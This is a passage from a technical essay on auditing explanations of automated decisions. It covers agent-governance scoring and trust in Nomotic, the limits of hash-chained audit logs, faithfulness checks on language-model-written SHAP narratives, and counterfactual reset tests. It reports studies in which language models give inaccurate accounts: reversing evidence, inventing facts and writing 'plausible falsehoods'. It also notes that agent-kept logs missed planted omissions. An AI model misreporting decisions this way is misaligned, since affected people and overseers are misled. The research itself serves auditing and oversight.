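kept between 0 and 1. The last term prevents thirteen good scores from hiding one very bad one. The software allows an action that scores 0.7 or more, denies one that scores 0.3 or less, and passes anything in between to a further stage. Some dimensions can also veto an action, which sets the overall score to 0.

The table shows the documented defaults applied to an agent that may write to customer records and has done so before with approval. In this example, every confidence is 1, the agent is well below its rate limits, and the operator has defined the agent's boundaries but no optional checks.

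| Dimension | Reason for the score | Weight | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Writing is permitted | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| Authority | No checks configured | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Resources | Far below the limits | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| Behavioural consistency | Agent has written before | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Cascading impact | Writes rank as medium | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Stakeholder impact | Target includes "customer" | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
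| Incident detection | No suspicious pattern | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| Isolation | Target inside boundaries | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| Timing | No constraints set | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Precedent | Similar writes approved | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Transparency | Details complete | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Human override | No approval needed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Ethics | No rules configured | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
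| Jurisdiction | No location data | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| **Total** | | **18.1** | | **15.66** |

The weighted average is 15.66 / 18.1, or about 0.865. A trust score of 0.30 lowers it to 0.825, since 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.04. No dimension scores below 0.2, so the last term is zero, and the software allows the write by a wide margin.

If trust falls below 0.30, the human-override dimension vetoes the action, but if that is the only veto, the software sends the action to a person instead of denying it. Falling trust alone therefore can't explain an automatic denial of this write. A denial would require a veto from another dimension or much lower scores elsewhere. Even with trust at 0.30 and the largest possible deduction for a single low score, the weighted average would still have to drop from 0.865 to 0.40.

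Even if a poor record of past behaviour reduced the behavioural consistency score to 0, the total would be 0.71, which is still enough to allow the write. If the software had also denied most of the agent's earlier writes, precedent would score 0.3 and the total would fall to 0.69. That is in the middle band, where an action goes to a human reviewer if trust is below 0.4, according to Nomotic's *Three-Tier Evaluation*.

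Trust matters more under stricter settings. The "ultra strict" preset on the same page allows an action only if it scores at least 0.85. If the weights stayed the same, the write would score 0.865 at neutral trust and pass, but at a trust of 0.30 it would score 0.825 and go to a reviewer. "Trust was low" would then be a faithful explanation of the referral. Nomotic's *Weights and Vetoes* gives an example in which an agent triggers three security flags in a week and loses trust, and the result is again human review.

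Nomotic's pages differ on some details. Its *Unified Confidence Score (UCS)* gives a simpler formula and puts typical denials at up to 0.39, although 0.825 counts as "allow" there too. One page lists eight dimensions with a veto and another lists nine. An assessor judging a real denial would need the record of that run.

Suppose the agent in the sample had tried to write to a record outside its boundaries. The isolation dimension would have vetoed the action regardless of the ratio, the use of "research" or the trust score. The explanation could still match the sample text word for word. Every statement in it would be correct, but it would omit the reason for the denial.

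### How past behaviour can affect later verdicts

Past behaviour does affect Nomotic's verdicts in other ways. Trust carries over from one verdict to the next, and Nomotic's *Trust Model* describes a cycle in which agents that lose trust face stricter scrutiny even for routine actions. According to Nomotic's page on behavioural fingerprints, drift can lower the behavioural-consistency score and, past a threshold, trust as well. Nomotic's *Contextual Evaluation* also describes a search for patterns across dimensions. For example, if trust is falling while the agent acts increasingly often, the software becomes more likely to refer a borderline action to a person.

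Some optional features can lead to an outright denial. Nomotic's *Behavioral Trajectory Engine* projects an agent's drift forward and estimates how likely the agent is to break its contract. If the operator has turned on automatic intervention, the software can respond by denying everything the agent attempts for five minutes. Drift towards a contract limit could then cause a denial even if the agent has not broken the limit, so a faithful explanation would mention the five-minute stop and the forecast behind it. Operators can also add their own code for borderline cases, which can deny an action for any reason they choose.

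The sample explanation could therefore be right about an indirect cause. For example, a breach on Monday might coincide with drift that lowers the agent's trust, and the lower trust might send a borderline action to a reviewer on Tuesday. To show this, the explanation would have to list the earlier events in order and give the trust score from just before the verdict.

Nomotic's fuller record, the BehaviorLedger, could supply both, but an operator has to switch it on. Its trace covers eleven steps, from adjusting trust for idle time to the final stage of review, but they don't include a check of contract limits. Nomotic also links each entry to earlier decisions that affected it through trust. An assessor would look in the trace for the step marked as having produced the verdict and read its inputs, because the software assembles the rest of the entry, including a summary of trust and drift,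 after the verdict.

The *Architecture Overview* page states that the same inputs always produce the same decision. Those inputs must include trust and history, since the same write can pass one day and go to a reviewer the next. According to *Counterfactual Behavioral Replay*, Nomotic can also rerun an agent's recorded actions under different thresholds or contracts.

### What a hash chain proves

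Nomotic stores its audit records in a hash chain. The hash of each record is computed from the record's contents together with the previous record's hash:

hash₁ = SHA-256(seed + record₁)

hash₂ = SHA-256(hash₁ + record₂)

Records can be linked in a chain of hashes, computed with a standard method such as SHA-256. If someone changes a figure in record 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Nomotic's *Hash-Chained Audit Trail* lists insertions, deletions and changes of order among the other alterations that a chain exposes. This protection is useful because staff may alter records temporarily. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which one account described staff changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

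An operator who controls a whole hash chain can alter one record and recompute every later hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) therefore recommends that another party hold a checkpoint, a copy of the hash at a given moment. Signed receipts can give outside auditors similar assurance. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs as 0 (no protection), 1 (append-only storage), 2 (hash chains) or 3 (digital signatures). Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

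Even at the top grade, a log doesn't show why the software decided as it did. If Nomotic stores a trust score of 0.45 beside a denial and hashes the two together, the hash is evidence that both were in the record, but it would protect a score that played no part in the denial just as well. If the software took the snapshot after the verdict, the chain preserves a value that came too late to affect it. Emirdag's draft states explicitly that such evidence shows what was recorded and that nobody has altered it, not whether the recorded action was correct.

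A chain also can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If a veto is never logged, every entry can be authentic while the reason for the denial is missing. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes verification but lists three emails, while the mail server shows four. They also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

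Checks can also miss false entries. Brandes invented a record of a decision about a data label, then falsified it by changing a dissenting vote and a dissenting model output to agreement. The false version passed all four of Brandes's automated checks, including one meant to catch records created long after the decision. Only a comparison with a log kept by someone else would have exposed it.

The timing check has the same weakness, because a timestamp is just another entry. To support a claim about when it calculated a cancellation rate, a platform needs a second source, such as the job log of the database that did the calculation. Preferably, the team behind the suspension software shouldn't be able to edit that source.

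### Explanations built on an agent's history

*HCI-EDM* (2026) proposes that explanations should cite episodes from an agent's own history. Suppose a delivery agent runs into a problem and changes its route. The system searches its memory for similar episodes that went well and shows them with their performance scores, instead of asking a language model for reasons. Each episode must score at least 0.87 for similarity, 0.8 for planning efficiency and 4 out of 5 for how completely its trace can be inspected. The system copies these figures from stored records so that a language model can't invent them. If no episode qualifies, it reports that it has no precedent.

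A system that can withhold an explanation is a clear improvement on one that always produces a reason. In a simulation with 120 episodes, 91 per cent of the explanations were independently verifiable, compared with 43 per cent of those based on a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The average time to understand a decision fell from 42.3 to 20.7 seconds, but this is weak evidence about people because proxy models stood in for the human overseers.

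The cited episodes existed before the decision, which meets half of the timing check, but the method doesn't show that the agent consulted them when it chose the route. *HCI-EDM* presents the method as evidence of whether similar decisions have succeeded before, not of how the agent reached this one. A platform could similarly tell a driver that earlier suspensions of this kind had proved justified. That might support the policy, but it wouldn't tell the driver what triggered their own suspension.

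Another problem is that the memory keeps only episodes that scored well, so a strategy that worked 3 times and failed 30 times might appear with 3 successes and no failures. An overseer deciding whether to step in needs to see the failures too.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) uses the record of the run being explained. For each requirement of a task, the method compares what the agent did next with the evidence it had so far. Suppose an agent has to confirm a travel date and then books a flight. The booking implies that the agent regarded the date as settled, so the method looks in the trace for evidence that it was, separating the agent's own statements from results returned by outside tools. Fixed rules then label any mismatch, and a constrained language generator writes the explanation.

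This is closer to a timing check, because it compares an action with the evidence available at that step. It still relies on inferring what the agent took as settled from what it did next, and the available evidence may not have influenced the action. Developers of rule-based governance software have an easier task because they can record exactly which values the software read when it made the decision.

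## Checking whether the written narrative matches the evidence behind it

A written explanation can misreport the evidence even when every signal it cites existed before the decision. This happens easily when a language model writes the explanation.

Many systems now use a statistical model to make predictions and a language model to write the explanations. For example, a statistical model predicts that a borrower will default, and the lender refuses the loan. A language model then receives the inputs with the largest attributions (usually SHAP values), the applicant's figures for those inputs, and often the averages for other people. It writes a letter to the applicant explaining the refusal.

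To check the letter, a second language model reads it without seeing the attributions and fills in a form. For each input mentioned, the form records its value, its importance, and whether it counted for or against the applicant, all as stated in the letter. An ordinary program then compares the form with the data the first model received.

### Scoring a narrative about a driver

Suppose a ride-hailing platform uses a statistical model to decide which drivers to suspend. The table shows the four largest attributions for one suspended driver. A positive number means the signal pushed towards suspension.

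| Signal | Value | Attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rate | 18% | +0.24 | 1 |
| Share of trips at night | 70% | −0.11 | 2 |
| Average rating | 4.6 | +0.08 | 3 |
| Complaints this quarter | 2 | +0.05 | 4 |

The language model writes: "We suspended your account mainly because you cancelled 18 per cent of your trips. Your average rating of 4.4 and your driving mostly at night also counted against you."

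Value accuracy is the share of stated values that are correct. Sign accuracy is the share of signals with the correct direction, and rank accuracy is the share in the correct place. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, calculate all three with one formula:

accuracy = Σ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*) / (n − number of missing entries)

Here xⱼ is the entry on the form for signal j, and xⱼ* is the true entry. δ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and n is the number of signals. The sum leaves out missing entries. Completeness is the share of the top signals that the narrative mentions.

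| Measure | Cancellations | Night trips | Rating | Complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Right | Missing | Wrong | Missing | 1/2 = 50% |
| Sign | Right | Wrong | Right | Missing | 2/3 = 67% |
| Rank | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Missing | 1/3 = 33% |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3/4 = 75% |

The error about night trips is the most harmful, because these trips counted in the driver's favour and a driver who believes the message may give them up. Yet the formula penalises this error less than the swapped order of night trips and rating, which it counts as two rank errors. An assessor should therefore report the measures separately instead of averaging them. Completeness matters because a message that mentioned only the cancellation rate would score 100 per cent on the other three measures.

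Researchers also treat missing entries differently. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a missing value as correct, which would raise this message's value accuracy from 50 per cent to at least 67 per cent. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### How the check developed

Early work relied on readers' opinions to evaluate narratives. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced SHAPstories, narratives written from SHAP values, and reported that over 90 per cent of the general public surveyed found them convincing. This is evidence that the narratives are plausible, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

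*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) adds an automatic grader, a second language model that compares each narrative with the attributions and grades its accuracy as 0 or 1. A developer can then hide a bad narrative and show a chart instead. At first, the grader regularly missed narratives that gave the right values but the wrong direction for a feature's effect, so the researchers had to explicitly instruct it to check for this error.

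Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used the language model only to extract the claims and left the comparison to a program. In their test, the check flagged all 60 narratives written from shuffled attributions. This was easier than catching a single error, because any shuffle moves at least two signals and the check needed to find only one error. It wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narratives written by people. Seven other human-written narratives contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so having people write the narratives would not remove the need for a check.

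Some tools for researchers now include similar checks. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that its checker verified 87 to 96 per cent of the claims in machine-written accounts, depending on the type of analysis.

### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied the check to four datasets: German loan applicants, Saudi employees, law students and Portuguese secondary-school students. They trained a model on each and chose 100 people for whom it predicted a bad outcome, such as defaulting or failing an exam. They linked each prediction to a decision to refuse a loan, refuse a promotion, reject a law school application or require remedial classes. Five language models then wrote a letter to each person, using the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows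 average scores across the four datasets, in per cent.

| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.9 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 99.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 97.0 |

All five models usually gave the right figures, but the two small ones often got the direction wrong. A reader who checks only the figures would miss most of these errors.

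In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the letter presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. The researchers use the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. In the German loan data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described such features correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 per cent of the time.

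The averages in the table make the weaker models look better than they are. A language model that called every feature a reason for refusal would be right about every unfavourable one without using the attributions. When a feature was favourable, the two small models presented it as a reason for refusal 51 to 59 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time. An auditor should therefore calculate sign accuracy separately for the features that counted in a person's favour.

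For a third of the students, none of the evidence in the prompt supported the refusal, because all three top features pushed towards passing. These students still had to take remedial classes because a predicted 10 per cent chance of failing was enough to require them. An accurate letter would have to explain that the main factors were all favourable and that the student had crossed the threshold anyway. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B instead presented favourable features as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

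GPT-4o mini even changed the facts. Some employees had received job offers from other companies, but their letters described such offers as "limited" and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. The model had replaced these employees' actual value for job offers with the most common value among promoted employees, then generated an explanation to fit.

These results depend on the extractor, a Grok model whose developer had made none of the letter-writing models. The researchers checked 100 of its forms by hand and found 94 fully correct. Only one of the roughly 300 signs in those forms was wrong, so extraction errors can't explain the gap between 71 and 99 per cent.

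### Unequal errors between groups

A language model can make the same mistake about everyone and still mislead some groups more than others. In the data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because it treated only long experience as a strength. Fifty-three per cent of the women had this much experience, compared with 26 per cent of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini's letters were right about whether the most important feature counted for or against the employee for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

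There was a similar gap in accuracy between employees aged 30 or under (34 per cent) and older ones (67 per cent). To test whether age itself mattered, Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled the younger employees as older and left the rest of their profiles unchanged. Accuracy hardly moved, from 34 to 32 per cent, so the cause was the work experience in the profile, not the stated age.

Hiding attributes such as sex, age and health from the language model therefore doesn't solve the problem, and can make the narrative less accurate. For women, GPT-4o mini gave 95.6 per cent of values correctly when the prompt included these three attributes, but only 84.2 per cent when it left them out.

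Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences of this kind, but treated groups differently in other ways. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's law school letters, 38 per cent of those to non-white applicants and 12 per cent of those to white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The statement was true, but it used up some of the 250 words allowed. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 per cent of the features outside the top three when the prompt gave the applicant's race, and 28 per cent when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls.

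GPT-4o mini made a more serious error with students in poor health. It mentioned their health in 28 per cent of letters, and nearly half of those mentions presented it as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health.

The only setup without significant differences between groups combined one of the two most expensive models with a prompt that left out the protected attributes. Lenders therefore face a difficult choice if they run small models on their own computers to keep applicants' data private, since those models tend to write less accurate letters. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, though, and Van den Bulck and colleagues expect accuracy to keep improving.

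### One credit-risk explanation

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a worse failure. An applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture, and the credit model estimated a 94 per cent risk of default. The loan amount had by far the largest attribution (+0.33), but the written explanation didn't mention it. The reasons it gave were the applicant's housing status, income, age and loan purpose.

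Of the four checkable claims, only the one about housing matched the attributions. The other three reversed the evidence, since income (−0.057), age (−0.009) and the loan's purpose (−0.072) had all lowered the predicted risk. The prompt had listed the main factors with their directions and told the language model to explain them. The developers had also removed randomness from the writing process, but the system would still produce the same wrong text every time.

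This is a single case with a small language model from 2023, and Pratama and Tseng say it gives no failure rate. But it does show that careful prompting can't guarantee an accurate text. They propose three automatic checks: every feature in the text must be among those supplied, each feature's direction must match, and the most important feature must appear. This text failed all three. If a text fails, they recommend using a fixed template instead.

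### Does the narrative depend on the evidence?

A language model may be able to write a believable explanation from general knowledge of lending or ride-hailing, without using the attributions. For example, too many cancellations will sound like a good reason to suspend almost any driver. An auditor can test for this by replacing the decision model with an untrained copy, whose internal settings are random, and keeping the prompt otherwise the same. If the narrative hardly changes, the language model is probably writing from general knowledge.

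*DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's narratives depend on its input, using a system that predicts how well chemicals dissolve. Another language model compared 30 pairs of narratives and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The average was 1.83, so the narratives depended heavily on the input.

Some of that difference is to be expected, because the language model also receives the prediction, and an untrained copy makes different predictions. The conclusions would therefore differ even if the reasons were generic. Agreement on conclusions was the lowest, at 1.37, compared with 1.90 for causes. An assessor could also compare two narratives written from the same trained model to see how much they vary by chance. Even a clear pass doesn't show that the narratives are accurate, because a language model that reversed every sign would also produce different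 narratives for the trained and untrained models.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran a sharper test, in which the right answer was known. They reversed the order of the attributions and flipped every sign, so scoring goals, for example, appeared to reduce a football team's chance of winning a man-of-the-match award. A language model that followed the altered data should have matched the original signs only about 4 per cent of the time. The models tested matched them between 15 and 31 per cent of the time, which suggests that they were correcting evidence that seemed unreasonable.

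This habit could hide the faults an auditor is looking for. Suppose a bug makes a suspension model count complaints in a driver's favour. The attributions would reveal the bug, but the language model might write that complaints counted against the driver, because that is what anyone would expect.

### Repairing narratives

He and Martens use the check to correct narratives as well as to score them. After each draft, the extractor lists the errors and the writing model revises the narrative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 out of 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after a second. Because the same model extracted the claims for both the feedback and the final score, some of the gain may come from wording that is easier for that model to read.

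Counterintuitive features remained difficult in some versions of the system. Ambiguous wording also made extraction harder, because it is difficult to rank a factor that "slightly" improved the odds against one that gave a "minor" boost. He and Martens therefore also tried a majority vote among five extractors. In other cases the feedback was too vague. The writing model never corrected one savings figure because the feedback reported an error without giving the right value.

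Attempts to improve the narratives' style made them less accurate. When He and Martens added a component that suggested smoother transitions, rank accuracy fell from 90.5 to 86 per cent, and 28 of the 100 narratives still had errors at the end. The component sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which disturbed their order, or reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense.

### What a perfect score leaves out

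Van den Bulck and colleagues reproduce a letter that scored perfectly on value, sign and rank. It says that a low account balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments over time". The attribution shows that the balance pushed towards refusal, but not why. The letter also advises the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48, although the language model had not tested whether this would lead to approval. None of the four measures covers either statement.

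Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using perplexity to detect unreasonable background claims. When they rewrote 47 background claims to be less sensible, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But it did not rise consistently in narratives written from the flipped attributions, perhaps because language models are good at making a false reason sound natural.

The check also assumes that the attributions are faithful. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that their scores reflect faithfulness to the decision model only if the SHAP values are faithful.

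The attribution values that a narrative is checked against may themselves misrepresent what drove the decision. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. The values correlated modestly with the size of each feature's effect (about 0.26), but hardly at all with its direction. A narrative that copied the sign of every SHAP value would score 100 per cent for sign accuracy, but could still be wrong about whether each feature raised or lowered the model's output.

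Attributions can also be right about a model but leave out something that affected the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's credit data, earlier defaults ranked sixteenth out of seventeen inputs, but the lender's internal loan grade, which partly reflects credit history, ranked second. A letter based on the top few inputs would match the attributions but not mention an earlier default, even if that default had counted against the applicant through the loan grade.

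Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, go further by testing claims on the decision model itself. In their experiments, language models explained the behaviour of AI players in a video game. If a draft claims that a player made a pickaxe to gather iron, the system removes the iron from the scene and runs the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

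Kim and colleagues scored each finished explanation by deriving predictions from it and checking how many came true when they ran the player. A language model that simply wrote an explanation scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness. Asking a language model to reflect on its own draft raised faithfulness to 0.18, and testing the claims on the player raised it to 0.46.

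## Testing whether the decision changes when the cited signals change

The figures can be accurate, the timestamps early and the letter consistent with its attributions even when a cited signal had no effect on the decision. To find out whether it did, an assessor has to change the signal and replay the decision, much as Kim and colleagues removed the iron and ran the video-game player again.

### The reset test

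The assessor needs the decision record, the version of the procedure that made the decision, and a baseline chosen in advance. The test has four steps:

1. Replay the decision unchanged. If the outcome differs from the recorded one, stop, because something that mattered is missing from the record.
2. Reset each cited signal to its baseline, one at a time.
3. Reset all the cited signals together.
4. Reset important signals that the explanation left out, first alone and then together with the cited ones.

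Suppose the driver with a score of 0.75 reads, "We suspended your account because of your cancellations and complaints." The limit is 0.6, and the baseline is the average for other drivers. The table gives the results under the score rule alone and then when the driver has also failed the photo check.

| Replay | Score | Score rule only | With failed photo check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.75 | Suspended | Suspended |
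| Cancellations reset | 0.55 | Not suspended | Suspended |
| Complaints reset | 0.75 | Suspended | Suspended |
| Cancellations and complaints reset | 0.55 | Not suspended | Suspended |
| Mismatch reset | 0.63 | Suspended | Suspended |
| Photo check reset to a pass | 0.75 | n/a | Suspended |
| Photo check and cancellations reset | 0.55 | n/a | Not suspended |

Under the score rule alone, cancellations pass the test. Complaints are a spurious reason, because this driver has an average level of complaints and resetting them never changes anything.

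While the failed photo check remains in place, resetting the cited signals, separately or together, does not change the decision. An assessor who stopped at step 3 would call both reasons spurious and would be wrong about cancellations. The last row shows that the platform had two separate grounds for the suspension and mentioned only one.

A cited reason is spurious if resetting its signal makes no difference to the outcome, whatever other signals the assessor resets with it. The explanation is incomplete if resetting an uncited signal changes the outcome, alone or together with cited ones. If the outcome changes only when the assessor resets two cited signals together, either signal was enough without the other, and the explanation was right to name both. Recording the score also helps, because a reset that raises it shows that the signal counted in the driver's favour and that the explanation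 got the direction wrong.

For a model with many inputs, calling a signal "spurious" means only that changing it did not change the decision in the input combinations the assessor had time to try.

### Changing the policy is a different test

Nomotic's replay tool changes the policy and keeps the signals the same. In its sample output, a threshold of 0.9 changes 23 of 847 verdicts, making 18 stricter and 5 looser. A higher threshold alone can't loosen a verdict, so an operator who got this result would have to find out what else had changed.

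This kind of replay tests the policy. A limit of 0.8 would save the account of every driver who scored below 0.8, including this one, whether the score came from cancellations, location mismatch or complaints. The result therefore supports "because of your cancellations" no more than "because of location mismatch". To test a stated reason, the assessor has to keep the policy as it was and change the signal cited in that reason.

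### How SHAP and LIME work

Step 4 requires a shortlist of uncited signals, which feature attribution can produce with little effort. Many written explanations also start from attributions, so it matters what attribution scores measure.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Its steps are:

1. Set every signal to its baseline and record the model's output.
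2. Switch the signals to the person's real values one at a time, and note how much each switch changes the output.
3. Do the same for every possible order of switching.
4. Average the changes for each signal.

As a formula, the value for signal i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of signals, S is a set of signals already switched, |S| is the size of that set, and v is the output. The sum runs over every set that leaves out i.

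The driver's score starts at the peer average of 0.43. Switching cancellations first raises it to 0.63, and mismatch then raises it to 0.75. In the opposite order, mismatch raises it to 0.55 and cancellations then raise it to 0.75. Cancellations add 0.20, mismatch adds 0.12 and complaints add 0 in either order, because the rule is a weighted sum. As the essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* explains, a signal's SHAP value in such a model is its coefficient times its value, minus the average effect. When signals interact, different orders give different answers, and averaging them hides the differences.

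With n signals there are 2ⁿ sets to try, so practical versions avoid trying them all. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), KernelSHAP tries a sample of the sets, fills in the missing signals from a background sample of real people, and estimates the values by weighted regression.

An assessor also has to know which output the values describe. Suppose the output is the decision, with 1 for suspension and 0 for no suspension. Cancellations then get a Shapley value of 1 and mismatch gets 0, because cancellations take the driver past 0.6 in either order. Yet mismatch accounts for more than a third of the rise in the score. A letter based on the score's attributions would probably give mismatch as the second reason, and that reason would fail the reset test.

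LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the person's data, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. For the driver's score they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are the rule's own weights and would be the same for any driver.

LIME gives complaints 0.2 because more complaints would raise the score, and SHAP gives them 0 because this driver has no more than average. Both are correct. LIME can also be applied to the decision instead of the score. If no copy differs from the driver by more than 0.1 on any signal, every copy scores at least 0.65, so the platform would suspend all of them and all three coefficients are zero.

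| Result | Cancellations | Mismatch | Complaints | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the score | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | How far the signal moved the score from the peer average |
| Shapley value of the decision | 1 | 0 | 0 | The signal's share of the credit for the suspension |
| LIME coefficient for the score | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | How steeply the score rises with the signal |
| Reset test | Outcome changes | No change | No change | Whether the driver would have kept the account at the baseline value |

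A signal's share of the credit doesn't show whether changing that signal would change the decision. Suppose a score over the limit and a failed photo check are each enough for suspension. Whichever is counted first gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of one half. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would still have led to suspension. If the platform instead suspends only drivers who exceed the limit and also fail the check, whichever is counted second gets all the credit. Each value is again one half, but both signals are now but-for causes. A driver who sees "50 per cent photo check" therefore can't tell whether passing the check would have prevented the suspension.

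### Problems with behavioural data

Signals computed from the same events often can't vary separately, so resetting one at a time can produce impossible cases. Suppose the platform uses a cancellation rate and a completion rate, and every accepted trip counts towards one or the other. A driver with 9 cancellations in 50 trips has rates of 18 and 82 per cent. Resetting the cancellation rate to 10 per cent while leaving the completion rate at 82 describes a driver who can't exist, and a statistical model's response to that driver may reveal little about how it treats real ones. As Patel notes, SHAP and LIME routinely create such cases, because KernelSHAP combines one person's data with another's and LIME varies each feature independently.

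The remedy is to edit the events and recompute every signal from them. If four of the cancelled trips become completed ones, the cancellation rate becomes 10 per cent and the completion rate 90 per cent. The assessor needs the trip log and the code that processes it, and has to decide what would have happened instead of the cancellations. If the driver had never accepted those four trips, the cancellation rate would be 5 in 46, or 10.9 per cent. The edited replay can't show which of the two rates the model used, but it can show whether the cancellations affected the decision, which is more useful for most drivers to know.

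Another version of SHAP avoids impossible people by filling in the missing signals from people who resemble the person being assessed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call this version observational and the ordinary one interventional. The observational version has a serious drawback for this purpose because it can give a large attribution to a completely irrelevant feature, according to earlier work cited by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

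Correlated signals also make importance rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are collinear, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Retraining a model with a different random seed produced unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their credit example, income ranks first in roughly half of 20 retrainings and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half, so the reason given in a refused applicant's letter could depend on the seed.

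One recommendation is to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report ties, which brings reversals below 1 per cent. But the average doesn't describe the one model used to refuse the loan. An assessor reviewing a past decision should test the model that made it, and use the average only as a warning that another training run might have led to a different reason.

Past decisions also complicate the test, because they affect later signals. Suppose an AI agent has a trust score of 0.38, and its governance software refers a borderline action to a person because the score is under 0.4. Resetting trust to 0.5 prevents the referral, so "trust was low" passes the test. But if the software had allowed one more action the day before, the agent would have avoided a deduction of 0.05 and gained 0.01, giving it a score of 0.44 and no referral. To find this, the assessor has to change the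 earlier ruling and replay everything after it. However, the agent might have acted differently after the changed ruling, so the log becomes less reliable with each step of the replay.

Models and thresholds can also change between a decision and a test. If the platform has since lowered its threshold to 0.5, resetting cancellations to the peer average gives a score of 0.55, which no longer prevents the suspension, and a faithful explanation fails the test. Rerunning the original case wouldn't reveal the change, because its score of 0.75 leads to suspension under either threshold. The assessor therefore has to check the version as well as the outcome. Organisations can prepare by archiving each version of the model, its settings and the code that computes the signals, but this takes storage and maintenance, and a company that rents a model from a supplier may be unable to do it. If the old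 version no longer exists, the assessor should report the explanation as untestable.

If a procedure is partly random, a single replay proves little. An assessor can run the unchanged case many times to see how much the result varies, then do the same after the reset. Patel used this kind of control on a model that predicts income from US census data. Grouping ages into bands changed LIME's attribution for age, but in four of six set-ups the change was no larger than the variation between repeated runs on identical data. KernelSHAP's changes were larger than its run-to-run variation in all six. Depending on the set-up, between 45 and 94 per cent of people had a large change in SHAP attribution but no change in predicted class. A change in attribution is therefore poor evidence that the decision would have changed.

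### When attribution methods disagree or mislead

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where, according to one method, bankruptcy counted towards the denial and, according to another, it counted against it. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to be worse for more complex models.

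In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

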